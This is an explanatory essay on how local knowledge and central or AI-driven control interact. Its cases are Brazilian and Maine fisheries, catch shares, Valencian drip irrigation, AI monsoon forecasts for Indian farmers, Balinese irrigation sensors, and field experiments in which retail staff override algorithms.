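In 1970 and 1971, the anthropologist John Cordell studied canoe fishers in the estuary at Valença, a port in the Brazilian state of Bahia. They timed their fishing by the moon and the tides, which determine where fish gather and when a crew can work a net. Cordell (1989), in *Social Marginality and Sea Tenure in Bahia*, reports that although the region's fishers were poor and marginal, some groups controlled valuable waters and had systems for allocating the right to fish there.

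The national fisheries agency, Sudepe, then tried to modernize the fishery by introducing nylon nets, which were stronger than the traditional cotton ones. The agency meant to help the canoe fishers, but they could not afford the nets, according to SES Library's *Valenca Canoe Fishery* (2022). Entrepreneurs from outside fishing bought the nets and hired inexperienced crews, who ignored the existing rules, and conflict followed.

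The order of events is clearer than the dates. One SES Library entry dates the programme to the 1950s and another to 1960, but Brazil did not create Sudepe until 1962. If Sudepe ran the programme, the nets must have arrived in 1962 or later, but before Cordell finished his fieldwork.

The Bahia case is much closer to the destruction of coordination than the Newfoundland case. It doesn't fit neatly under override or bypass, because nobody ordered the canoe fishers to abandon their rules, and they did not leave by choice. Newcomers who had never accepted the rules arrived with better equipment. A rule about whose turn it is to fish a spot works only if everyone who can reach that spot respects it. An agency that counted modern nets or tonnes of fish would have recorded the newcomers as a success.

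Cordell's *The Lunar-Tide Fishing Cycle in Northeastern Brazil* describes two other pressures on the canoe fishers besides the nets: competition from trawlers and a fall in the relative price of the mullet and catfish they caught. Their position would probably have worsened even if the agency had not intervened. The evidence of harm to them is stronger than any evidence of harm to the fish. If the newcomers only caught fish that the canoe fishers would otherwise have caught, the total catch might not have changed much.

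The agency might have avoided some of the damage by lending nets to crews that already fished the estuary, or by requiring anyone who received a net to follow the local rules. For either approach, officials would first have had to learn that those rules existed.

### Maine's lobster territories

Maine's lobster fishers have also divided up the water, and they enforce the divisions themselves. The anthropologist James Acheson described the system in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). Anyone who wants to catch lobsters needs both a state licence and the acceptance of the people who fish out of a particular harbour. Each harbour group claims the waters nearby. If an outsider sets traps there, someone may tie a knot around the marker buoy as a warning. If the outsider does not leave, someone may cut the buoy's line, and the trap is lost on the seabed.

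Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory. Most mainland groups defended the water close to their harbour but mixed with their neighbours farther out. Around some islands, fishers defended the whole boundary and kept the number of boats low. Fishers there caught more lobsters per trap, and the lobsters were larger. This suggests that excluding people helped the remaining fishers and perhaps the lobsters, though some of the islands may have had better grounds to begin with.

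None of this was legal, since a state licence did not confine its holder to one harbour's waters and cutting another person's gear was a crime. In 1995 Maine's legislature gave lobster fishers a formal role with a zone management law. The state capped the number of traps each person could use and divided the coast into seven zones, each with a council that licensed fishers elect. A council can propose rules on three matters: the number of traps per person, the number of traps on one line and the hours of fishing. If two-thirds of those voting in the zone approve, the state can turn the proposal into an enforceable regulation. Fishers soon used this power to lower their trap limits.

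The law gave legal standing to fishers' ability to make certain rules for themselves, but it did not legalize the old harbour territories. Each zone contains many territories, and a fisher who cuts a rival's line still breaks the law. Monhegan Island is an exception. In 1998, after a dispute with mainland boats, the legislature reserved the waters around it for participants in the island's own lobster fishery.

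Maine's lobster landings rose from roughly 20 million pounds a year for much of the 20th century to more than 130 million in 2016, and have fallen since. The zone law can't have caused much of the increase, which began before 1995. Warmer water probably helped, as did the loss of cod, which eat young lobsters. Maine also had strict conservation rules long before the zones, including a ban on keeping very large lobsters and females marked as breeders. It is safer to conclude that giving fishers legal power over some of the rules did not prevent a productive fishery.

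The arrangement also disadvantages outsiders, because harbour groups can keep out newcomers who would do no harm as well as destructive ones. Zones later gained a say in how many new fishers could enter, and some newcomers have waited many years for a licence.

### When centrally set shares work better

The best evidence for central control of fisheries comes from catch shares. A manager limits the year's total catch and gives each boat, company or community a fixed share of it, which the holder can often sell. Under one quota for the whole fleet, every skipper has a reason to race for fish before the quota runs out. A skipper with a guaranteed share can wait for better weather or prices, and gains if a healthier stock allows a larger quota later.

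In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined 11,135 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its annual catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded annual catch. By 2003, collapse was about half as common among fisheries with catch shares as among the others.

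The difference is large, but countries did not adopt catch shares at random. Those that adopted them tended to have capable governments and may have chosen fisheries that were already easier to manage. Costello and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences. Catch is also an imperfect measure of the fish in the sea. When a manager cuts the quota to protect a stock, the smaller catch can make the stock look collapsed. Off Newfoundland, the trawlers' catches rose even though the stock was in trouble.

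Later studies support a narrower claim. In 2010 Timothy Essington compared North American fisheries before and after they adopted catch shares and found that catches and fishing rates became steadier, but did not find that stocks generally grew larger. In a 2012 study of 345 stocks, Michael Melnychuk and colleagues found overfishing much less often where managers capped the catch than where they limited only fishing effort. Fleets with a single shared quota did nearly as well as those with individual shares, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the cap. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not. They found that catch shares generally lengthened the season, which is good evidence that they slow the race to fish.

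Dividing up the quota was not enough to protect Newfoundland's cod. In the 1980s, each of the large offshore companies already held a fixed percentage of the offshore cod quota, which let it spread its fishing over the year and keep its plants busy. But these fixed shares could not prevent overfishing because the total quota was too high.

For such a quota to protect a stock, managers need an estimate of the stock's size that does not depend mainly on the catch rates of the fleet they regulate. When two indices of abundance diverge, managers need to find out why before combining them, and set a low quota in the meantime. They also have to count recreational catches and fish that crews throw back dead, and be willing to cut the total quota even when companies and plant workers will lose income. Quota holders need to believe they will keep their shares long enough to benefit from restraint.

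A catch share gives its holder a right to a quantity of fish, but not to a place. On open water that may be enough. In an estuary like Valença's, fishers still have to decide who casts a net at which spot on which tide, and a quota office in the capital is unlikely to do that for them. If holders can sell their shares freely, wealthier people may buy them and bring in crews who do not know the local rules, as the owners of nylon nets did in Valença.

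## Automated irrigation and AI advice to farmers

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have shared canal water since the Middle Ages through self-run associations called irrigation communities. After a severe drought in 1995, the Spanish authorities promoted drip irrigation, which pipes water to each plant and releases it slowly. Communities across the region's citrus belt adopted it. The equipment is automated with ordinary timers and valves, but it moves decisions from the field to a control room, as an AI scheduler would.

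### Drip irrigation in Valencia

On a traditional canal, farmers flood their fields when their turn comes and spread fertilizer separately. In a centralized drip system, staff at a pumping station set the watering times for whole groups of plots and dissolve fertilizer in the water, a practice called fertigation. Farmers no longer decide when to water, how much water to use or which fertilizer to give their trees. In return, they save the hours they spent tending the flow and spreading fertilizer, which matters to anyone with another job.

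*The landing of parachuted technology* (Poblador, Sanchis-Ibor and Kuper, 2021) traces how two fruit-growing communities adopted centralized fertigation. The state offered subsidies that required quick action, and private companies installed a standard design that took no account of how farmers made collective decisions. The farmers' own representatives chose the centralized system, but it proved too rigid for members who wanted to grow several crops or farm organically. The communities had to redesign it to regain control and meet their needs.

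Centralized fertigation is rigid because a shared pipe carries one mixture of water and fertilizer at a time. Organic rules exclude most synthetic fertilizers, so an organic grower on that pipe needs the community to change the mixture or send plain water at separate hours. *Centralized fertigation and citrus organic farming* concludes that small organic producers were largely overlooked in the process, though the communities were able to negotiate settlements. It also identifies a gap in the law on adding fertilizer to irrigation water.

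These associations adopted the optimizer themselves, under pressure from a subsidy with a deadline. Nobody ordered them to centralize, and their members did not drift away. Because the associations still ran the system, they could also change it, unlike the villagers at Chiregad in Nepal after officials replaced their water managers.

Sanchis Ibor, García Molla and Avellá Reus (2017), in *Effects of drip irrigation promotion policies on water use and irrigation costs*, interviewed 77 associations about conditions before and after the switch to drip irrigation. The water savings are hard to sum up in one figure because an association knows how much water it delivers, but some of the water that flooding seems to waste drains to a neighbour or refills the aquifer. The invented figures below show how much this can affect the savings.

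| Arrangement | Water applied | Used by crops or evaporated | Returned to aquifer or neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Drip on the same land | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| Drip, with the saved water used on new land | 100 | 94 | 6 |

In the second row, the association's meter would record a saving of 34 units, but only 8 more units would remain for other users. If farmers used the saved water to irrigate new land, other users would end up with less than before. In the Cànyoles valley, south-west of Valencia, researchers have linked the switch to drip irrigation with higher crop water needs and larger electricity bills for pumping groundwater. Wells there have replaced medieval canals.

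Participation is harder to assess. Management of the pipes and water has become more centralized in parts of the region, and some older associations have merged. Farmers who no longer tend the water have fewer reasons to meet at the canal or learn how their soil absorbs it. But some growers run the equipment differently from how its designers intended, so they have kept enough knowledge to correct it. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on coordination, for example by comparing meeting attendance, disputes or rule-breaking before and after the change.

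### India's monsoon forecasts

A forecast leaves the decision with the farmer, but it can influence millions of farmers at once. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Planting just after continuous rain begins usually gives farmers a longer growing season and a better harvest, but farmers who plant after a false start may lose their seed in the dry spell that follows.

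Farmers usually judge the date from past experience, word of mouth and government bulletins, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the University of Chicago group that produced the forecasts. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, found that most farmers in the state of Telangana rely on other farmers for weather information, and that fewer than 10% report getting any from the government.

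Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how the system worked:

1. They defined the start of the rains as the first sufficiently wet five-day spell with no damaging dry spell in the next 30 days.
2. Using 124 years of rain-gauge records, they calculated the chance that the rains would start in each coming week, given that they had not started yet.
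3. They combined these chances with rainfall predictions from two AI weather models, one from Google and one from Europe's weather forecasting centre.
4. The ministry sent the resulting probabilities to farmers every week by phone message.

The second step approximates what farmers already know from looking outside. If the rains have not started by 26 June in an area around 18°N, it gives a 42% chance that they will start in the following week, whereas a fixed calendar average gives 9%. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared six AI models to select the two used in the system. Even these two could not reliably improve on the updated historical odds more than a week ahead, so the researchers combined the models' forecasts with those odds.

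The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined system scored about 15% better than the updated odds for forecasts one week ahead. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted to four weeks.

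The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the system because it reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that the system predicted the pause three weeks ahead and that farmers had no other forecast of it. The commission's secretariat is based in a Chicago laboratory that helped with the programme, but Aitken and colleagues publicly archived the forecasts as they made them, so others can check the claim. They calculate that the 2025 forecasts scored about 20% better than the fixed calendar average. By their own reasoning this is a weak comparison, since farmers know more than the calendar, but the system also beat the updated odds that year.

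Delivery was less successful. In seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains had already begun, by the researchers' definition, before any message went out. In another five, one message arrived one to three days after the rains began. The accuracy evaluation excludes these late forecasts, which is reasonable for judging the model but makes the service look more useful than it was.

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-assisted forecasts for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports a stated margin of error of about four days. The department's separate forecast for Kerala, the southern state where the monsoon first arrives, missed by about five days beyond its four-day margin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). That miss is weak evidence about the block forecasts' accuracy,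 because the date in Kerala is a poor guide to when rain starts elsewhere. No accuracy results for the block forecasts' first season appear to have been released.

### Effects on planting

Nobody has yet published results showing how the 2025 forecasts changed planting. In a trial in Odisha, officials randomly chose 57 blocks to receive the forecasts by voice call as well as text, while about 60 others received only texts. Harigaya (2025), *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, lists planting dates, crop choice and crop damage among the outcomes. Since both groups received the forecasts, the trial can measure only what the calls added. PxD, a non-profit that sends advice to farmers' phones, marks the trial as completed in its register entry, *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, but gives no findings there.

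The best evidence that such forecasts change farming comes from an earlier trial in 250 Telangana villages, which used a seasonal forecast from a German climate institute. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) found in *The value of forecasts* that farmers who received it changed how much land they planted, which crops they grew and how much they spent. Those who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected invested 34% more before harvest, while those who received bad news cut back. Overall, food consumption rose by 7%.

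Other trials had broadly similar results. Innovation Commission counts six trials, and five of them found that farmers changed their behaviour. The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month and may have overlooked the ones about weather. Four of the six trials estimated gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a maximum saving of $560 per farmer, citing the World Bank. That figure can't describe the ministry's 2025 programme, which did not include Telangana.

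A trial in Pakistan suggests that forecasts prompt neighbours to talk more, rather than replacing their conversation as in the bypass that Acemoglu and colleagues model. Rudder and Viviano (2023), in *Bundling Weather Forecasts and Agronomic Advisory for Farmers in Pakistan*, planned to vary the share of farmers in each community who received information. Innovation Commission reports that where more neighbours received forecasts, farmers discussed the weather more and adjusted their work, even if they had received nothing themselves. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring an effect on coordination. It shows that farmers pass forecasts on, but not whether they agree on planting dates or share water differently.

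### When everyone gets the same advice

All farmers within each of the 28 forecast areas received the same probabilities. Each area spans two degrees of latitude and two of longitude, roughly eight times the size of Bali. The average area had 1.4 million recipients. If the farmers in an area respond in the same way, they will plant at the same time without having agreed to do so.

Planting at the same time can starve pests, but the Javanese research suggests that this benefit weakens over thousands of hectares. Water shortage is the more obvious problem. Suppose 1,000 farmers with one field each share a canal that can soak 500 fields a week, and an adviser tells them all to plant now. Half of them won't have enough water that week, even if the adviser was right about the weather.

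Giving farmers probabilities can reduce the crowding. Suppose the message gives a 30% risk of a damaging dry spell, and the highest risk a farmer will accept is spread evenly across farmers from 0% to 60%. Then 500 of the 1,000 farmers plant. If the risk falls to 10% the next week, another 333 plant, and the canal can serve everyone. Aitken and colleagues chose probabilities for a related reason: a family with outside income can survive a loss that would ruin a family without it.

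Their case for the forecasts does not cover crowding, however, because it rests on a model in which a farmer's results depend only on the weather and the farmer's own circumstances, not on what the neighbours do. They also propose judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions in response. A message that sent everyone to the canal in the same week would pass that test.

Prices raise a similar problem. Suppose a 10% larger harvest of some crop lowers its price by 20%. If only one village uses a forecast to grow 10% more, it will earn 10% more. But if every village does so, each will earn 12% less, although people who buy the food will gain. A trial in 250 villages is too small to reveal this fall in income, because those villages hardly affect the market price.

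Farmers who follow the same advice also make the same mistakes. J-PAL reports that the forecast in the Telangana trial was right in each of the past ten years, and about 73% of the time in tests over fifty years. If 100 villages each judged the season independently and were right 60% of the time, about 40 would be wrong in a typical year, but hardly ever all of them. If they all followed a forecast that was right 73% of the time, the average number wrong would fall to 27, but all 100 would be wrong together in about one year in four. Real villages would fall somewhere in between, since neighbours already share much of their information and not all of them would follow the forecast.

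These dangers are probably modest for the forecasts India has sent so far. The programme concentrates on farmers who depend on rain, and one farmer's use of rain doesn't reduce what others get. Rain also leads these farmers to plant at similar times. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how the late monsoon and erratic June rains of 2026 shortened the sowing period, which would have led farmers to sow at around the same time with or without a forecast. Planting at the same time would matter more where farmers share canal water or compete for hired labour and tractors.

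Researchers could measure whether crowding, in which many farmers act on the same advice, does harm. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* describes a pilot in Telangana that sent monsoon forecasts to 30% of farmers in some sub-districts and 90% in others. If crowding does harm, each recipient should gain less in the sub-districts where 90% received the forecast. The pilot collected data on harvests and household finances, but PxD has posted no results, and neither its 2024 nor its 2025 plans list pests or shared water among the outcomes. Meanwhile, OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to help bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million smallholders within three years.

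### Sensors in Balinese subaks

Engineers in Bali have begun to design automatic controls for the subaks' water. In *Design Model of Subak Smart Irrigation*, Wijaya, Peling and Janardana say that subaks manage water effectively but use it inefficiently, and propose a system that supplies water according to the needs of the rice. *Prototype Sistem Irigasi Subak berbasis Fuzzy Logic Menggunakan Wireless Sensor Network* describes a system in which sensors in the fields send data on water demand to a controller, which distributes the water.

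Both designs use fuzzy logic, an older form of AI that handles rules with vague terms such as "dry". A controller might treat a field as 70% dry and 30% moist. If its rules open the gate fully for dry soil and one-fifth of the way for moist soil, it opens the gate 76% of the way.

The engineers chose a narrow objective for these designs. A moisture sensor cannot detect that several subaks have agreed to leave their fields dry to starve pests, or that an upstream farmer has promised to take less water. A controller that responded only to dry soil could break both agreements while distributing water exactly as its designers intended. Programmers could prevent this by entering the temple schedule as a limit on when each gate may open, but they would first have to ask the subaks for that schedule.

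Whether farmers can refuse an automated system depends on what the equipment controls. A subak can ignore readings from sensors like those in *Quantification of Water Balance of Terraced Paddy Field in Northern Bali* (2023), which only monitored the weather, soil and water on a terrace. Another prototype uses motors to open and close floodgates, which affects everyone downstream. A single farmer cannot opt out of a shared gate, and the subak can only if its members hold the controls.

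Nobody appears to have measured how any of these tools affects coordination within or between subaks. Even their simpler benefits often lack evidence. *TIRTA (Teknologi IoT untuk Irigasi Terkendali dan Automasi)* (2025), which describes automatic irrigation in a village in eastern Bali, reports that the project did not evaluate long-term effects, cost savings or gains in output. Prototypes this small are unlikely to have displaced much, so researchers still have time to collect a baseline.

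Sensors could also address the farmers' complaint that hotels are unmonitored. Metering a hotel's well would provide monitoring the farmers want and leave them in control of their gates.

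## Whether AI can replace local knowledge inside firms

Companies suit central control better than irrigation canals do. A company usually owns its branches, records every sale and can judge a decision by its effect on profit. Decisions in one branch also often affect the others. Two cafés in the same chain can share a delivery, or take each other's customers by running rival offers. Headquarters can plan for this because it sees both cafés, while each manager sees only one. Hayek's objection was that headquarters could not know enough about each café. If AI removes that obstacle, local control becomes harder to justify, because local managers get tired, follow habits and may favour their own branch at the expense of the chain.

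### A model of two managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this argument with a model of two local managers, who might each run a café, and a headquarters. It has three stages:

1. The parties agree who will own the cafés. Under central ownership, headquarters owns both. Under local ownership, each manager owns one.
2. Each party decides how much effort to put in, such as the time a manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance.
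3. All three work together and bargain over the proceeds.

Ownership affects effort because it changes what each party could earn if bargaining failed. Knowing local tastes strengthens the bargaining position of a manager who owns a café, because that manager could run it alone, a fallback that a manager who owns nothing lacks. Each party keeps only part of what its effort adds, so all three put in less effort than would be best for the group. An arrangement that makes everyone try harder therefore produces more.

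In their model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing a joint gain. Each party receives the average of what it would add if the parties joined one at a time in random order. They assume that the two managers cannot form a partnership without headquarters. A manager joins last one time in three, and joins when only headquarters is present one time in six. In the remaining half of cases, headquarters has not yet joined, so the manager adds only what one person can produce alone.

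Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds an amount *v* when the manager works with headquarters and they control only that manager's café. Two numbers describe how this changes in other circumstances:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1. The same hour adds λ*v* if headquarters controls both cafés and can coordinate them.
- The local autonomy parameter, α, lies between 0 and 1. The same hour adds α*v* if the manager owns the café and runs it alone.

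The payment for arriving last is the same under either form of ownership, because all three parties and both cafés are then present. The rest of the manager's reward for the extra hour is:

Central ownership: λ*v*/6

Local ownership: *v*/6 + α*v*/2

Central ownership gives the manager more reason to work when λ*v*/6 is greater than *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Multiplying both sides by 6 and dividing by *v* gives

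λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always tries harder under central ownership, because owning the cafés improves its fallback. So when the condition holds, all three parties try harder and the chain produces more. Even when the condition fails, central ownership can be better if headquarters' effort matters enough.

With α = 0.2, an hour that a manager works alone adds a fifth of the value it would add with headquarters' help. The threshold is then 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6, so coordination has to make the manager's hour worth at least 60% more.

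In the model, all three parties end up working together no matter who owns the cafés, so ownership matters only by affecting how much effort they make. The model does not compare the quality of central and local decisions, which is the subject of most arguments about planning.

### When knowledge cannot move

The model represents Hayek's objection by adding a second kind of asset, knowledge of each café's neighbourhood, which only the local manager can hold. A café is worthless without this knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, they cannot use the second café. The manager's reward therefore loses the coordination gain and falls from λ*v*/6 to *v*/6. Headquarters gains nothing from ownership either, since it cannot run any café without a manager. Local ownership is then better whenever managers can produce anything by themselves, however large λ is.

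If *v* is $30 and α is 0.2, the variable part of the manager's reward for an extra hour is as follows.

| λ | Headquarters owns, knowledge can move | Headquarters owns, knowledge cannot move | Managers own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $6.50 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 2.0 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 |

AI can move a firm from the third column to the second by turning what the manager knows into records or a trained model that headquarters can own. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again. As the first row shows, making knowledge transferable does not by itself favour the centre. In a simpler version with one entrepreneur and a headquarters, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly find that the better owner of transferable knowledge depends on how much each one's effort contributes.

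AI also increases the number of branches that headquarters can keep track of. If a chain has *N* managers and headquarters can handle only *K* of their branches, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés with α = 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.41 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.20 if it can handle them all. AI has brought about this increase in capacity more plainly than any other change in the model, since software can read every branch's sales each night, which a room of planners could not do.

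The model assumes that knowledge is transferred completely and permanently, but what a manager knows about a neighbourhood goes out of date. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website crashed after an AI agent took inaccurate advice from an old wiki. Even after headquarters has copied its managers' knowledge, someone needs to notice when that knowledge is no longer true, and managers may have less reason to keep learning under central ownership.

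### The evidence for centralization so far

Some companies took decisions away from their branches long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked and how much of it.

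Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add evidence from whole industries. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Private-equity firms have increasingly combined small companies into chains, and their "add-on" purchases rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger.

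The company cases illustrate the model well. The industry figures are weaker support, because a large firm can leave most decisions to its branches, and firms may grow for reasons unrelated to information. Nearly all of this evidence also predates the "transformative AI" in the model's premise, which could do all the cognitive work that people can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

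They also name several conditions that could still favour decentralization:

- People may keep an advantage where knowledge is hard to record, as in reading a customer's face, or where cases are too rare to supply much data.
- Distance causes delay. A rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth.
- Nobody can foresee every contingency, so even a firm run entirely by AI agents may need to let some of them act on their own authority.
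- Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can keep control dispersed, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist.
- In turbulent periods, fast reactions to local information may be worth more than coordination.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first advantage to shrink as AI improves, and in their workshop slides they reply that it "fights the premise" of transformative AI. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is less helpful to a company choosing how to use a particular system this year, because the company has to find out what that system misses.

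### AI in the hands of local managers

AI could also carry knowledge from headquarters to the branches. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, Goldfarb points out that the tacit knowledge in a franchise, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is often at headquarters, while a manual already sets out many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once took a large company's resources, and would need the chain less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but think headquarters would keep its advantage wherever branches depend heavily on one another.

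In the model, AI that helps managers work alone raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. AI might also raise λ by improving coordination, but λ must rise by 0.3 to offset each increase of 0.1 in α. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect AI to centralize firms, because the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster at helping managers work alone or at helping them coordinate.

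Goldfarb also argues that coordination does not require common ownership. Millions of small sellers use Shopify or Amazon's marketplace for payments and logistics but make their own business decisions. Whether AI spreads power in this way depends on how widely available it is, which Goldfarb expects to be influenced by regulation and by competition between AI developers. A seller who relies on one platform may have little more independence than a franchisee if the platform can change its terms.

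Good evidence shows that AI can make people on the spot more productive. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery service Instacart, in which AI guidance improved productivity and service quality. Who benefited most depended strongly on experience. But Goldfarb's argument is about decisions, and higher productivity does not mean that the shoppers gained any say over them.

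### When staff can overrule the algorithm

Several companies have measured what their staff know that an algorithm does not, by letting staff overrule it in some cases and not others. The best-known early experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), took place at an American car parts retailer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains the design. An algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag products that stores should stop stocking. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's choices. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

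Three later studies varied what staff were free to change:

- Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, studied the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers can cut the prices an algorithm sets. In an experiment with 650,000 products, the company blocked all such cuts for a randomly chosen group.
- Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm.
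- Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied 553 workers at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines. Some workers could not change the AI system's restocking decisions, some could change them freely, and some could make at most two reductions per machine.

| Experiment | What staff could do | Result compared with no human changes |
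|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Keep products the algorithm would drop | Profit 5.77% lower |
| Huelden and colleagues | Cut prices | Revenue higher, no significant effect on profit |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Change the demand forecast | Profit 4.92% higher |
| Zhao and colleagues, free changes | Change restocking decisions | Inventory 1.95% lower, sales 1.19% lower |
| Zhao and colleagues, limited changes | Make two reductions per machine | Inventory 1.28% lower, no loss of sales |

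Unrestricted overrides lowered performance in the car-parts stores and reduced the vending company's sales. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier research on public services and similarly concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. It also reports that people who see an algorithm's advice pay more attention to whatever the advice emphasizes, often without realizing it. Employees who check an algorithm's output may therefore contribute less of their own knowledge than they would if they were deciding alone.

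Buyers did much better with new products. In the 2020 experiment, following the buyers raised profit by more than 23% on products in their growth stage. The overall result was a loss because most car parts are past that stage. A new part has no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, but the buyers could ask the suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which parts are failing before retailers do. In interviews, the buyers confirmed that they and the suppliers often exchanged such information.

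New products stand out in the later studies too. Zhao and colleagues found some of the largest gains from limited overrides on growth-stage products, and others among experienced workers. In a web appendix to the 2025 study, Kesavan and colleagues report that merchants' changes helped growth-stage products much more than established ones, although only 521 of the 17,476 products were growth-stage. Both results support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's exception for cases with little data.

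The 2025 gain came from established products with high margins as well as from new products. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top three-tenths accounted for slightly more than all of it. In three of the lower tenths, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. The merchants may have given more thought to the products that mattered most to the business.

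Kesavan and colleagues also explain how a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change to the forecast, the variance of the new error is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

A merchant's changes to the algorithm's forecast add noise of their own, Var(η). The changes make the forecast more precise only if they offset the algorithm's errors by enough to outweigh that noise, which requires the covariance between the changes and the errors to be below −½Var(η). In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

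A company can therefore gain by filtering what its staff contribute. The limit of two reductions per machine filtered overrides without a new prediction tool, because workers who had to ration them chose better ones. Huelden and colleagues used a formula to rank managers' price cuts by expected profit margin. In a separate experiment with 32,000 products, profit rose when Zalando blocked cuts the formula ranked poorly. In the larger experiment, cuts it ranked well increased profit.

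The experiments behind the 2020 loss and the 2025 gain differed in the decisions and products involved as well as in the stage at which people stepped in, so comparing them cannot show whether that stage caused the different results. It could matter because merchants who correct a forecast leave the final calculation to the algorithm. Staff may also overrule an algorithm because they distrust it. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes laboratory experiments and data from a multinational retailer in which managers reacted especially strongly to errors by AI systems.

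### Whose knowledge the experiments test

Most of these experiments compare people with algorithms, so they don't test whether branches or headquarters should decide. The car-parts buyers worked centrally and chose stock for stores across the country. At Zalando, managers chose one discount for all countries, while the central algorithm set a separate discount for each, responding to local differences that they ignored.

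The supermarket managers in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a 2010 study, were closer to Hayek's man on the spot. They moved orders that an automated system had scheduled for peak days to quieter ones, because the system ignored the cost of handling goods in the store. The researchers then built a method that learned from these changes and balanced the workload better than the managers did. Software thus captured local staff's correction of a narrow objective, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument predicts, but it could do so only because the managers had been free to change the system's orders.

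Amazon is now having a similar dispute in its warehouses. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's reporting by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes software that recommends where warehouse staff should work. Some managers ignored its recommendations or asked engineers to turn it off, and Amazon's internal documents mention overstaffing and time records altered to hide hours. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers complained that the software moved people away from urgent work and didn't account for individual workers' strengths. Planning documents listed enforcing the software's decisions as a goal for 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the system in only a few American warehouses and that managers still made the final decisions.

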